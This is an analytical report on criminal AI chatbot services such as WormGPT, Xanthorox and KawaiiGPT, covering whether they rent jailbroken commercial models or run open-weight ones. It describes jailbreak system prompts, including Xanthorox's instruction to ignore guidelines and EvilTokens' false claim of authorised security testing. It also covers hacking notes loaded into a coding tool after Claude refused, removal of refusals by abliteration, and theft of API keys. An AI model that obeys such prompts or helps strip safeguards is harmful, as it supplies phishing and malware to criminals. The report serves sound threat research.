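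Lin and colleagues estimated revenue only for WormGPT. They found that two cryptocurrency addresses used to sell it received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The payments continued for about five weeks after Last closed the original WormGPT, so some of the money may have gone to a copycat. The 57 payments in Ethereum were also oddly small. They totaled $1,542 and averaged about $27, less than any monthly price reported for the original product.

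Legitimate companies supplied hosting and payment systems as well as models. XXXGPT's demonstration bot stayed on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, although it broke Poe's rules. Three sellers took cryptocurrency payments through Sellix and BTCPay Server, and another ran a shop on the web host Netlify. Lin and colleagues reported the free bots to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the bots' names, but FlowGPT did not reply. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 bots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. OpenAI had a larger effect on the paid services when it retired its old Davinci models on 4 January 2024, which stopped WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT from working.

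### A search that started from open-weight models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with uncensored models and then looked for services that used them. The team, which included three of the Malla researchers, identified 11,598 such models on the download site Hugging Face. About three quarters of these are compressed copies of other models, so the number overstates their variety.

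One study started with 188 websites advertising uncensored chat and identified the models used by 65 of them. Of those, 52 (80 percent) offered at least one uncensored open-weight model, compared with less than 2 percent of the chatbots in the Malla census. The difference comes largely from where the researchers looked. Most of the 52 sites offer erotic role-play, and only 10 offer help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers could classify a site only if its traffic, settings or users revealed a model's name, so sites that hid their supplier well would be missing from the 65.

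Besides uncensored models, about 71 percent of the 52 sites offer closed models or open-weight models with their refusals intact. Muah.AI, a role-play service, gives customers who pay for a higher tier GPT-4 as well as the uncensored models in its basic product.

The same team searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted an application, and in the other 12, users explained how to build one at home. Because the team searched only for these names, the results can't show how common uncensored models are on the forums compared with jailbroken commercial ones.

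### Surveys of forum posts and products in 2026

Security companies have since studied much more criminal discussion, but their surveys give less detail about individual services. The Russian company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels, according to its *Threat Zone 2026*. Its *Dark AI* (2026) reports that more than 77 percent of the posts are about ways to get around the restrictions of public models, 22 percent are about uncensored models, and about 1 percent are about using AI throughout an attack.

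The 77 percent figure probably overstates how much criminals rely on jailbreaks. People who depend on jailbreaks have to keep asking for new ones as providers block the old ones, while someone who has downloaded an uncensored model has less reason to post again. BI.ZONE saw discussion of jailbreaks jump in December 2025 and January 2026, after several major model releases, which fits this explanation. "Public" models can also be open ones. The releases BI.ZONE lists include DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download.

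BI.ZONE classes about 30 percent of the uncensored models as public models with a built-in jailbreak prompt and 70 percent as open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious content. Some are free, and others cost between $6 and $990 a month.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) is a qualitative study of the products on sale, grouped into families such as FraudGPT and WormGPT. It gives no sample size. Rapid7 concludes that most offers use jailbreaks, wrappers, fine-tuned open-weight models or combinations of these, rather than models that criminals built, but doesn't rank these methods by frequency. It reports that FraudGPT has moved from standalone models towards wrappers around jailbroken commercial APIs. At the cheap end of the market, free tools and stolen accounts with ordinary AI services are often the default. Some sellers of the most expensive services claim to host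 their own models.

### Do commercial or open-weight models dominate?

Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro make the clearest case that criminal chatbots are mostly repackaged commercial models. By the end of 2025, they write, new brands no longer appeared every week, and a handful of services had become established. Most sold what they call "jailbreak-as-a-service". They attribute this to cost, since a criminal who jailbreaks a commercial model benefits from billions of dollars of research without paying for it. However, they give no count of services, and Xanthorox is the main one they examined in technical detail. Kriminal, a later example, runs mostly on rented Grok, according to SiliconANGLE.

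They also use the word "commercial" broadly. One of their examples is KawaiiGPT, a free wrapper that uses DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi-K2, have both released model weights, so KawaiiGPT is not evidence that criminals need closed models.

*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review of forum discussions by the security company ReliaQuest, reports that jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still circulate, but "the more durable preference appears to be shifting" towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum users value these models because they behave predictably, run privately and don't depend on a provider that can end a session. ReliaQuest's own summary, *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster cheaper and harder to detect*, states less cautiously that criminal preference "has shifted".

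ReliaQuest does not say how many posts it found, and some of the posts it quotes support the opposite view. One forum user called the special accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic give to vetted security professionals the only stable option. Other users asked where to get one, and one seller raised the price from $140 to as much as $600. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, but the users asking for them wanted commercial models with fewer refusals.

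The two companies mostly measure different things, so both could be right. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe branded services for sale, while ReliaQuest describes what forum users say they want to use. A person who can run Qwen on a home computer doesn't need to rent a criminal chatbot, so the remaining customers are people without the skill or hardware to do so, and a wrapper is the easiest thing to sell them. A move to local models could therefore increase the share of branded services that repackage commercial models, because the people most interested in open-weight models would be the ones leaving that market. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* for the first half of 2026 supports part of this account. Its analysts see more individuals running open-source AI tools locally, with less need for specialised underground services.

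What people say they prefer may also differ from what they use. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) draws on the same kind of forum posts as ReliaQuest, but finds that self-hosting is still mainly an ambition, though a growing one. Forum users estimated that a good private model costs $5,000 to $50,000 and takes three to 12 months to train. A seller of hacking tools concluded that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive". The two reports may differ partly because they cover different periods. One post in ReliaQuest's review mentions Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, so that review covers a later period, when newer open-weight models were available.

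The longest record comes from a university study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of forum posts for AI terms. The search found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them by hand. Discussion of specialised criminal models declined after early 2024, and most of it moved to jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024 users grew frustrated because a jailbreak often lasted only a few days, and many turned to open models that they could run offline, a shift close to the one ReliaQuest describes. But they found the offline models slower and generally much worse.

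Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026 and found forum members adopting Claude on a large scale from January. The members used it overwhelmingly for general programming to support illegal businesses, which usually requires neither a jailbreak nor a criminal chatbot. A debate about jailbroken and uncensored models omits this use, though it may be more common than the use of either. Its size can't be determined from the archive because Hughes and colleagues counted mentions of commercial products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini but not of Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek.

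Most branded criminal chatbots probably run on models hosted by other companies. The evidence for this is fairly good for 2023, but for 2025 and 2026 it rests on a few products that researchers have examined closely. Criminals' private use of open-weight models seems to be growing, though none of the surveys measures it.

BI.ZONE's finding that 70 percent of uncensored models are fine-tuned open-source ones is harder to reconcile with Trend Micro's account, because it concerns the products rather than users' preferences. The most likely explanation is that BI.ZONE includes models people can download for free, while Trend Micro concentrates on paid services. If BI.ZONE relied on the sellers' descriptions, some of the 70 percent may also be wrappers advertised as custom models. A new census modeled on Malla, in which researchers buy the services of 2026 and identify each backend by more than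 one method, could settle the question, but none of the 2026 surveys contains one.

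## How does a service built on a rented commercial model work?

To run a wrapper, a seller needs a website or Telegram bot, a small relay program and access to an account with a model provider. When a buyer asks for a phishing email, the message goes first to the seller's server, where the program checks that the buyer has paid. The program then combines the seller's system prompt, the earlier messages and the new one into a single request, adds the account's secret key and sends it to the provider's API.

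The provider checks the key and may run the text through a filter that looks for forbidden requests. If the request passes, the model writes an answer, which a second filter may check. The provider charges the account that owns the key and returns the answer to the seller's server, which shows it to the buyer under the service's own name. The provider receives the full text of the buyer's question, but it normally sees only the seller's account and internet address, not the buyer's.

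Some services add more steps between the customer and the commercial model. Xanthorox's Agentex tool is one, judging by the demonstration video that Sancho and colleagues watched. It runs on the customer's computer, requests code from Xanthorox through an API, and turns the code into a finished program. Xanthorox gets the code from the company that runs its model.

### Why a system prompt can weaken refusals

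Legitimate businesses often need to change how a model behaves. A tool for novelists may need to write a convincing villain, and a security company may need a model to discuss malware in more detail than an airline's help desk should. So developers train models to follow the system prompt closely and usually to prioritize it over the user's messages. The model can't check who wrote the system prompt or whether its claims about the user are true.

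Refusal is also a tendency the model learned in training, so it depends on all the text the model receives. The model can refuse a question in one context and answer it in another. A jailbreaking system prompt supplies a context in which answering seems appropriate, such as fiction or a professional setting. The operator can try different prompts until one works, and the program then sends that prompt with every customer's messages.

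A phishing service called EvilTokens works this way. Its operators built a jailbreak into the platform that falsely describes the work as authorised security testing, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Customers don't write or see this text, so they need no skill with AI. The digest also describes an attacker who targeted Mexican government agencies. Claude had refused the attacker's direct requests, but the attacker got further by placing hacking notes in a file that the coding tool loads at the start of every session.

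These methods don't always work. Google Threat Intelligence Group followed a Chinese hacking group that used Gemini several days a week, and found that Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that Google's policies forbid. The provider's separate filters don't have to follow the operator's system prompt, so they can block a request that the model would have answered. The provider also receives the jailbreak with every message, which can reveal the seller.

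### Who pays, and why sellers rent

In the simplest arrangement, the buyer pays the seller a flat monthly fee and the seller pays the provider for use. Unit 42 explains that providers usually bill by the token for both input and output. The model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the seller's program must resend the earlier conversation with each new question. The seller also pays for the system prompt each time, although some providers charge less for repeated text.

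To illustrate the cost with invented numbers, suppose the system prompt is 1,000 tokens long, each question is 100 tokens and each answer is 500. Over a conversation of ten questions, the program sends 38,000 tokens and receives 5,000. If the provider charges $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, the conversation costs:

38,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 5,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.114 + $0.075 ≈ $0.19

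A customer who has 30 such conversations a month costs the seller less than $6, which would leave a large profit on a $50 subscription, the price WormGPT 4 charges. A customer who has 30 a day would cost about $170 a month, and the seller would lose money. Flat fees therefore give sellers a reason to limit use, switch to a cheaper model or find access below the official price.

A seller who wants to own a model has to pay much of its cost before having any customers. Forum users quoted in an earlier Check Point digest put the cost of a good private model at $5,000 to $50,000. But 17 monthly subscriptions to Xanthorox would cover the lower figure, so the cost of training doesn't fully explain why sellers rent.

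Quality is probably a more important reason. Sancho and colleagues write that locally hosted models still can't match the major providers' models, which leaves criminal developers "little choice" but to jailbreak commercial ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise finds that criminals struggle to build custom models and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. Google mostly sees the criminals who use its own services, though, so it is likely to overestimate how many rent. Quality also matters less for simple work, since the original WormGPT wrote a persuasive phishing email with a small model from 2021.

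Renting also saves the seller from paying for powerful machines that sit idle when no customer is online. When a provider releases a better model, the seller can often switch to it by changing the model name in its requests, whereas a seller with a custom model would have to retrain it.

### Xanthorox

Xanthorox is the wrapper with the strongest published evidence, because outside researchers tested it and a model provider then confirmed that Xanthorox had used its models. Its developer presented it as an advance on WormGPT and EvilGPT, which he described as jailbreaks of existing models. He said Xanthorox used custom-built models on dedicated servers and didn't depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Customers had to pay the $300 monthly fee in cryptocurrency. A $2,500 annual package added custom fine-tuning, early access to new features, direct contact with the developer and 24-hour support.

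Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox to write two programs. One was a loader that decrypts hidden code and runs it while avoiding some of the Windows functions that security software watches. The other was a script that disguises JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, by scrambling its names and text. They judged that both programs worked as requested. The code was easy to read and came with setup instructions, so an attacker could have used it directly or built on it.

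The tests show that Xanthorox would write useful code for an attacker, but not that its code was better than that of other tools. Sancho and colleagues report no trial of the loader against antivirus software, and they did not give the same tasks to another model. They say that mainstream chatbots refuse all requests for malicious or disguised code. That is probably too strong, since companies often scramble JavaScript to protect their own work, and a request for scrambled code need not look criminal.

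Xanthorox was a poor source of information. It could not search the web or hidden sites, and it had no stolen card numbers or passwords. But it offered to write code for sorting the data collected by LummaStealer and RedLine, two kinds of malware that steal passwords and other information from infected computers.

The system prompt that Sancho and colleagues obtained had three main parts. The first was an instruction to ignore guidelines and moral limits. The second gave the model the personality of a flirtatious woman, which they suggest may have been there to amuse or annoy the customer. The third described tools for role-play and for looking up knowledge. Sancho and colleagues tried several ways to find a document collection behind the lookup tool but found no sign of one.

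They also asked Xanthorox to summarise the examples used to fine-tune it. It repeatedly described material that removed its inhibitions and gave it the same personality. They concluded that the fine-tuning had added a persona and reinforced the jailbreak but had supplied no specialist knowledge of crime. That fits the other tests, in which the chatbot had no information about recent software vulnerabilities. Whether Xanthorox was fine-tuned at all is less certain, because a model usually can't look up its own training examples. It could have produced the same summary by paraphrasing its system prompt.

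Xanthorox said that it ran on a Gemini Pro model. Google uses the name Gemini only for models on its own computers and calls its downloadable models Gemma, so if the answer was true, Xanthorox did not run on private servers as claimed. Trend Micro sent its findings to Google, which investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been "accessing our models in clear violation" of its rules on prohibited use. Google did not say which version Xanthorox had used or whether anyone had fine-tuned it.

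In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the seller had combined Gemini and the other commercial products behind Xanthorox with four free, open-source programs. Two of these, LibreChat and Open WebUI, provide chat windows. Crush is a coding assistant, and HexStrike AI connects a model to tools for testing computer security. The seller linked them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to outside software and data. Most of the product was therefore available elsewhere, free or for rent. The seller fitted the parts together and added the jailbreak, the persona and the brand.

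The agent with security tools that Google describes sounds more capable than the chatbot Trend Micro tested, which could not browse the web. The two companies may have examined different parts of the product or seen it at different times. Neither gives exact dates for its investigation.

### Which Gemini model did Xanthorox use?

Google's documentation doesn't support Sancho and colleagues' inference that Xanthorox ran on Gemini Pro 1.0. They based it on Xanthorox's reported context window of 72,000 tokens, but *Our next-generation model* (Pichai and Hassabis) and *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) both give Gemini 1.0 a window of 32,000 tokens. The limits and dates for later models come from Google's Gemini API changelog and Google Cloud documentation, including *Model versions and lifecycle*.

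| Model | Context window or input limit, in tokens | When developers could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32,000 | December 2023 to February 2025 on the Gemini API; to April 2025 on Vertex AI |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128,000 at launch; up to 2 million from June 2024 | From April 2024; last version due to retire from Vertex AI in September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,048,576 | From March 2025 |

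None of the models has a limit of 72,000 tokens. If Xanthorox could really handle that many, it wasn't running on Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose context window was less than half that size. A later Gemini model could have handled them easily, and the seller might have capped conversations at 72,000 tokens to save money. The chatbot may also have made up the number.

The dates also make Gemini 1.0 Pro less likely. Google dropped it from the Gemini API on 18 February 2025, the same month the seller began advertising Xanthorox openly on forums. Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, retired the model on 21 April. Any test after 21 April must have reached a different model. Xanthorox therefore probably used a later Gemini model than Trend Micro thought.

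The documentation also gives some reason to doubt the fine-tuning. Google ended fine-tuning for all models on the Gemini API on 27 May 2025, although Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists fine-tuning as available on Vertex AI. The Xanthorox projects that Google later shut down were in AI Studio, its website for developers who use the Gemini API. If the seller used only AI Studio, Xanthorox could not have run on a fine-tuned Gemini model after May 2025, and its persona must have come from the system prompt.

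### A WormGPT on Grok

The WormGPT that keanu advertised on BreachForums in February 2025 appears to be a simpler wrapper. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that the service's Telegram bot wrote a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer. Simonovich then used jailbreak techniques to ask about the underlying model, and the bot replied that it was Grok. A few days later he obtained the system prompt, which defined the WormGPT character and told the model to get around Grok's limits.

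A few days later, the bot disclosed a different prompt, in which the operator had told it not to reveal its instructions. The operator was asking the model to ignore its developer's rules but obey a new rule about secrecy.

Simonovich concludes that the operator was using the Grok API. This is probably right, because a prompt written to defeat Grok's safeguards would make little sense on another company's model, and other models seldom misidentify themselves as Grok. But all the evidence comes from the chatbot's own output, and Simonovich reports no confirmation from xAI. The evidence is therefore weaker than it is for Xanthorox or for Kriminal, whose website code also contained xAI's name. Simonovich traced the other WormGPT, sold by xzin0vich, to Mixtral, an open-weight model.

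### KawaiiGPT and GhostGPT

KawaiiGPT is a wrapper that is free to use. Unit 42 first identified it in July 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It is a text-only program for the Linux operating system that greets users with cute phrases before answering. Its creator claims that it uses a custom-built model, and Unit 42 leaves open whether that is true.

Unit 42's description suggests that the model doesn't run on the user's computer. The researchers could often install and start the program in less than five minutes on most versions of Linux. A competitive language model is usually too large to download that quickly and needs more powerful hardware than most home computers have. The creator's weekly report to users also mentions operating expenses, which the creator would have if the program sent messages to a paid service.

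If KawaiiGPT uses DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, as Ciancaglini and Sancho report, it is a thin program that can pass a question to any of several companies' models. It could keep working if one supplier closed its account, and send a refused question to another, though neither study shows KawaiiGPT doing either. The list of suppliers seems to be changing, since the weekly report refers to developments involving "Grok / Claude". The report claimed more than 500 registered users, a figure nobody outside the project has checked.

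GhostGPT's design is less clear. Abnormal Security's *How GhostGPT Empowers Cybercriminals with Uncensored AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot "likely" uses either a jailbroken version of ChatGPT or an open-source model. These are very different designs, and Abnormal Security publishes no system prompt, code or technical test that would favour one of them. Its researchers asked GhostGPT for a phishing email imitating the document-signing company Docusign and got a convincing template, but many models could have written it.

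Buyers paid $50 a week, $150 a month or $300 for three months for GhostGPT, according to Techzine. The seller promised not to log user activity. Even if kept, that promise would cover only the seller's own server, and if GhostGPT passes messages to OpenAI, OpenAI may keep records of them. The current evidence is too weak to confirm GhostGPT as either a wrapper or an open-weight service.

### How sellers get access to commercial models

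Some sellers apparently open an account and pay. Kriminal's code links to pages for topping up credit, which suggests that its operators do this. Criminals who don't sell chatbots can do the same. Check Point Research describes an operator who broke into more than 900 systems and used Claude through the standard API, without any known jailbreak, to maintain the software behind the attacks.

A model aggregator such as OpenRouter, which also appears in Kriminal's code, lets a seller offer several models and switch between them without signing up with each developer. Because requests pass through the aggregator, the developer may see less about where they came from.

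Other operators exploit free trials and promotional credit. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes Poison Claude, which collects $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and uses them to resell access to Anthropic's models. Its operators accidentally exposed part of their system, which showed nearly 900 active users. Another reseller claims to use credits meant for new companies, worth up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

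Resellers need many accounts to collect much of this credit, so they automate registration. Within a month, the identity company Okta, where Kirk works, recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for one AI video company's free trial. The attempts came from only 251 internet addresses, and many used disposable email accounts.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported similar methods among hacking groups linked to China. One group tried to use a program that registers premium AI accounts, gets past bot checks, and immediately cancels the accounts. Another used software that combines many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one address. Pooling accounts spreads the cost and makes it harder for a provider to see what any one person is doing. These groups wanted access for their own operations, but a chatbot seller could use the same tools, many of which are free on GitHub.

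### The trade in stolen access

The remaining source of access is theft, known as LLMjacking, which means using somebody else's cloud account, API key or unprotected server to run a language model without permission. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) dates the first reports to May 2024 and describes how attackers began by using models that victims had already enabled and later tried to enable others. They also placed relay servers in front of stolen accounts to share access without revealing the keys.

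Attackers can find keys in carelessly shared code, trick employees into giving up passwords, or infect computers with malware. The attacker who used Claude to maintain attack software also collected settings files from compromised websites to find keys to AI services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter. An OpenRouter key is especially useful because it gives access to many companies' models. Another advantage for the thief, according to Check Point Research, is that the provider's records will show the legitimate account holder's name.

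Kirk gives an idea of the supply of stolen API keys and accounts. Okta examined a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026 and came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a person logged in to a website and let a thief enter the account without the password or a second security check. The tokens covered technology companies as well as AI services, so the number of stolen AI accounts was smaller than the number of tokens.

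Resellers, which Unit 42 calls "transfer stations", sell this access. They give customers their own keys, collect payment and pass each request to whichever real account is available. The largest can handle tens of millions of API calls a day. In some cases, attackers found an exposed key and connected it to a transfer station within minutes.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces one such business from theft to sale. The authors' company, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots searched the internet for unprotected servers, other machines tested those servers, usually two to eight hours later, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers. Because the recorded sessions were attacks on decoys, they don't show how many thefts succeeded. They also include a separate campaign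 that made up 60 percent of the traffic by late January and seemed aimed at getting into companies' internal systems.

Many of the servers these bots look for run open-weight models on a company's own machines. A criminal chatbot that used one would be a wrapper around a hijacked server, and neither the model's developer nor a commercial API provider would see its traffic.

The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel studied sold access at 40 to 60 percent below normal prices. Kirk found discounts of 70 to 90 percent, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that Claude tokens sell in China for as little as 10 percent of the usual price. At Kirk's discounts, the heavy user in the earlier example would cost a chatbot seller between $17 and $51 a month instead of $170, so a $50 subscription could roughly break even or make a profit on that customer.

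Victims pay much more than thieves earn. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists recent losses of $25,000 for a software architect, $600,000 in credits for a company that tests AI, and nearly $1 million for another organisation. Unit 42 also describes a loss of nearly $1 million, possibly the same case. According to IBM's *LLMjacking*, one startup that normally paid $180 a month received a bill for $82,000 after two days. A reseller offering a 70 to 90 percent discount would collect $100,000 to $300,000 for usage that cost the victim $1 million.

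These are some of the worst cases, and most were reported by companies that sell protection against such theft, so they are weak evidence of what a typical loss is. Bills can grow quickly because many providers set no limit on use and send the invoice only at the end of a billing period. An attacker who controls a developer's account may also be able to remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

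Criminal chatbots probably account for only part of this trade. Unit 42 says many customers of transfer stations are software developers looking for cheap access, and Kirk thinks people in China very probably use resellers to get around regional restrictions. Microsoft has taken legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139 over stolen access to its AI services. But studies of Xanthorox, keanu's WormGPT and KawaiiGPT don't show whether the chatbots' operators used stolen keys.

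A chatbot seller could also buy from a transfer station without asking where the keys came from. Messages from the chatbot's users would then pass through both the seller and the transfer station, and either could read them. Unit 42 warns that transfer stations may switch customers to inferior models, so the seller might not know which model was answering.

### What renting prevents a seller from doing

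A wrapper's customers all depend on the same account or pool of accounts. If one customer attracts the provider's attention, the provider may close the account that serves everyone, so even a criminal seller has a reason to restrict what customers do. Xanthorox's developer said he banned phishing sites and copies of bank websites because of laws and regulations, but Sancho and colleagues argue that any operator in his position must also worry about the company that supplies the model.

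The same concern may limit a product's features. Sancho and colleagues suggest that Xanthorox lacked web access because Google could have noticed and blocked visits to malicious sites. They add that more detailed instructions to the chatbot make the provider more likely to flag a request. But Xanthorox had an internet option that didn't work, so the feature may have been broken. It also emerged later that the seller had connected commercial models to security-testing tools, which suggests he wasn't as cautious as this explanation requires.

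EvilTokens shows how an operator can reduce the risk without owning a model. It sends stolen emails to Llama models at Groq, a hosting company unrelated to xAI's Grok, to find payment details and write fraudulent messages. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only for translation, which looks harmless. Check Point Research thinks the operator deliberately keeps the riskiest work away from OpenAI's closer monitoring. Price and quality could also explain part of the choice, since the smaller Llama model is cheap enough to run on thousands of emails and GPT-4o-mini is good at translation.

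Stolen keys protect the seller's identity but make the service less reliable. A victim may notice the bill and cancel the key. Okta reports that some providers also detect the abuse, log users out and remove their payment cards. The seller then needs another key before customers complain.

Google disabled every account and AI Studio project it had linked to Xanthorox. Google did not say the service had closed, and losing Gemini would not necessarily have shut it down, because Xanthorox also used other commercial products.

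## Which services run on open-weight models, and does fine-tuning add criminal skill?

A seller who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't need an account that an AI provider could close. Several criminal chatbots, including the original WormGPT, appear to have used open-weight models. But the evidence usually identifies only the model, not who owned the computer it ran on. No good public evidence shows that any seller has trained a model to be better at crime. When researchers have been able to examine a service, the "hacker AI" has generally been an ordinary model that seldom refuses requests.

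### Hosting, refusal removal and criminal training

Advertisements blur three different things: running an open-weight model, removing its refusals, and training it on criminal material.

To run a model, the seller downloads its parameters, loads them onto a computer with enough memory and connects a chat window. The model gives the same answers it would give anyone else who ran it. Some open-weight models refuse requests much as ChatGPT does, while others never had safety training. In their 2025 study of Hugging Face, Lin and colleagues counted the unmodified release of Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, as uncensored because it has no built-in moderation. A seller can offer such a model as "uncensored AI" without changing it.

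One of the two main ways to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on conversations stripped of refusals and ethical warnings. Lin and colleagues found eight scripts that clean conversations like this by searching for a total of 227 stock phrases.

The other is abliteration, which needs no further training. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and researchers found that these numbers shift in a particular direction when the model refuses. Abliteration alters the model so that it can no longer represent that direction. According to Michigan Public, software can now do this automatically in as little as a few minutes. The technique has also become an open business. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports on a company named after it.

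Neither method adds information about crime to the model. Its information about malware and fraud comes from the code, articles and discussions in its training data. Refusals only keep users from getting at that information, so removing them can still matter a great deal to a user.

Training on criminal material could add knowledge, for instance if it included malware source code that the original developer had left out of the training data. But much of the "toxic" data in circulation isn't like this. Of the 398 toxic datasets that Lin and colleagues identified, at least 55 came from language models and 28 from online platforms such as Reddit and role-play forums. Text from another model can pass on some of that model's knowledge, but it is unlikely to contain criminal secrets.

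Sellers can also connect a model to a collection of documents. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model doesn't change, although a seller may describe it as "trained on" the documents.

| What the seller does | What changes | Can it add criminal knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
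| Runs the model as released | Nothing | No |
| Adds a jailbreak to the system prompt | The instructions sent with each message | No |
| Removes refusals | The parameters | No |
| Attaches documents | The text the model receives with a question | Only what the documents contain |
| Trains on criminal material | The parameters | Yes, in principle |

To test how well each method overcomes refusals, Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to 12 models made by each method and to the models they were made from. Abliterated models answered 68 percent of the requests, compared with 13 percent for their originals. Models trained on uncensored data answered 78 percent, compared with 21 percent for their originals. These rates are approximate because the researchers counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as an answer.

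Two AI models also rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 gave the abliterated and the fine-tuned models the same average, 4.40, while GPT-4o gave the abliterated models 4.32 and the fine-tuned models 4.43. The additional training did not clearly produce more harmful answers than removing refusals alone. This is only indirect evidence about skill, because the two groups were built from different original models and the raters did not run any of the code.

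### The original WormGPT

WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security that the service had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. GPT-J lacks the safety training that later chatbots received, so the developer had no refusals to remove. It was also designed to continue text rather than hold a conversation, so the developer probably added some training or a prompt to make it behave like a chatbot, but neither would have required criminal material.

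The developer said the model had become "5 or 6 times better" in learning and accuracy since its release and that its large dataset was the "game changer", but he gave no measurements. It isn't clear whether "dataset" meant training data or documents for the model to consult, though Krebs explains the word as "library". In the same interview, the developer admitted that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored AI. If so, the dataset made no difference a customer would notice.

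The identification of GPT-J also depends on his word, though naming a free model did not help sales. But claims about backends can spread without anyone checking them. Lin and colleagues write that GPT-J reportedly powers EscapeGPT as well, although the Malla study had traced EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5. EscapeGPT may have changed models, or the report may have been wrong.

### xzin0vich's WormGPT

According to Simonovich, the WormGPT that xzin0vich advertised in October 2024 ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Anyone can download Mixtral, but Mistral and several hosting companies have also sold access to it through APIs. The seller could have run it on a private server or paid one of these companies for each answer, and the customer would have seen the same replies either way.

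Simonovich identified the open-weight model behind xzin0vich's WormGPT but did not establish where it ran. The service may have been self-hosted or a wrapper. A leaked server configuration or a hosting company's records could settle the question.

### A leaked WormGPT on Mistral-7B

A leak in February 2026 gave researchers a much better view of another service called WormGPT. *ИИ в 2026*, a report by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, says the service consisted of Mistral-7B, a collection of cyberattack news summaries, and a system prompt. The prompt described the model as unrestricted and not taking part in malicious activity. Its advertising listed network scanning tools, but most of the advertised tools did not exist, and the service could only reply with text.

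Positive Technologies mentions no fine-tuning on criminal material. The only specialist content it describes is the collection of summarized news from cybersecurity websites. A customer could use a model with those summaries to learn about a recent attack, but could also read the same news for free.

In December 2026 the company published a broader study with the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University in St Petersburg. It concludes that sellers on criminal markets pass off ordinary language models as special AI for attacks and charge $60 to $700 for them, according to Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026). CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) describes the buyers as novices and puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month, so the higher prices may cover longer periods or extra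 features.

The December study's main example is a service whose source code had leaked. It ran an open Mistral model, drew its answers from public articles, and had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. Positive Technologies gave the same user figures for the February leak, so this is almost certainly the same service and shouldn't count as a second case. According to the study, another advertised feature, generating viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, was also fictional.

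The customer database posted on BreachForums that February supposedly covered more than 19,000 people. It may have come from a different WormGPT site, or the two counts may measure different things.

This is the best-documented case of a criminal chatbot running on an open-weight model, because its source code leaked. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the operator ran Mistral-7B on their own machine or rented access to it, and one case isn't enough to tell how common such chatbots are.

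### Have outsiders verified claims of self-hosting?

The seller of Luciferus claims it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Markovic reports that Sophos could not verify this but judged, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sophos also wrote that Luciferus "appears" to rely on an uncensored local model. Markovic describes no test that would show where the model runs, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen through an API, so even firmly identifying the model as Qwen would not show that it runs locally. The seller also offers a private model trained on a buyer's own data, with dedicated computing power. This private model would be the most interesting product to examine, but the test Markovic describes used only the cheapest subscription.

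Cyber Security News lists three DIG AI models: DIG-Uncensored for text and code, DIG-GPT for text, and DIG-Vision for images. According to Red Hot Cyber, the operator says only one of them uses "ChatGPT Turbo", apparently DIG-GPT. OpenAI has not released the weights of its Turbo models, so if the claim is true, DIG-GPT can't be self-hosted. DIG-Vision reportedly uses Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and run. DIG-Uncensored could be a self-hosted language model, but the only sign of this is that the service responds slowly, which Resecurity attributed to limited computing power.

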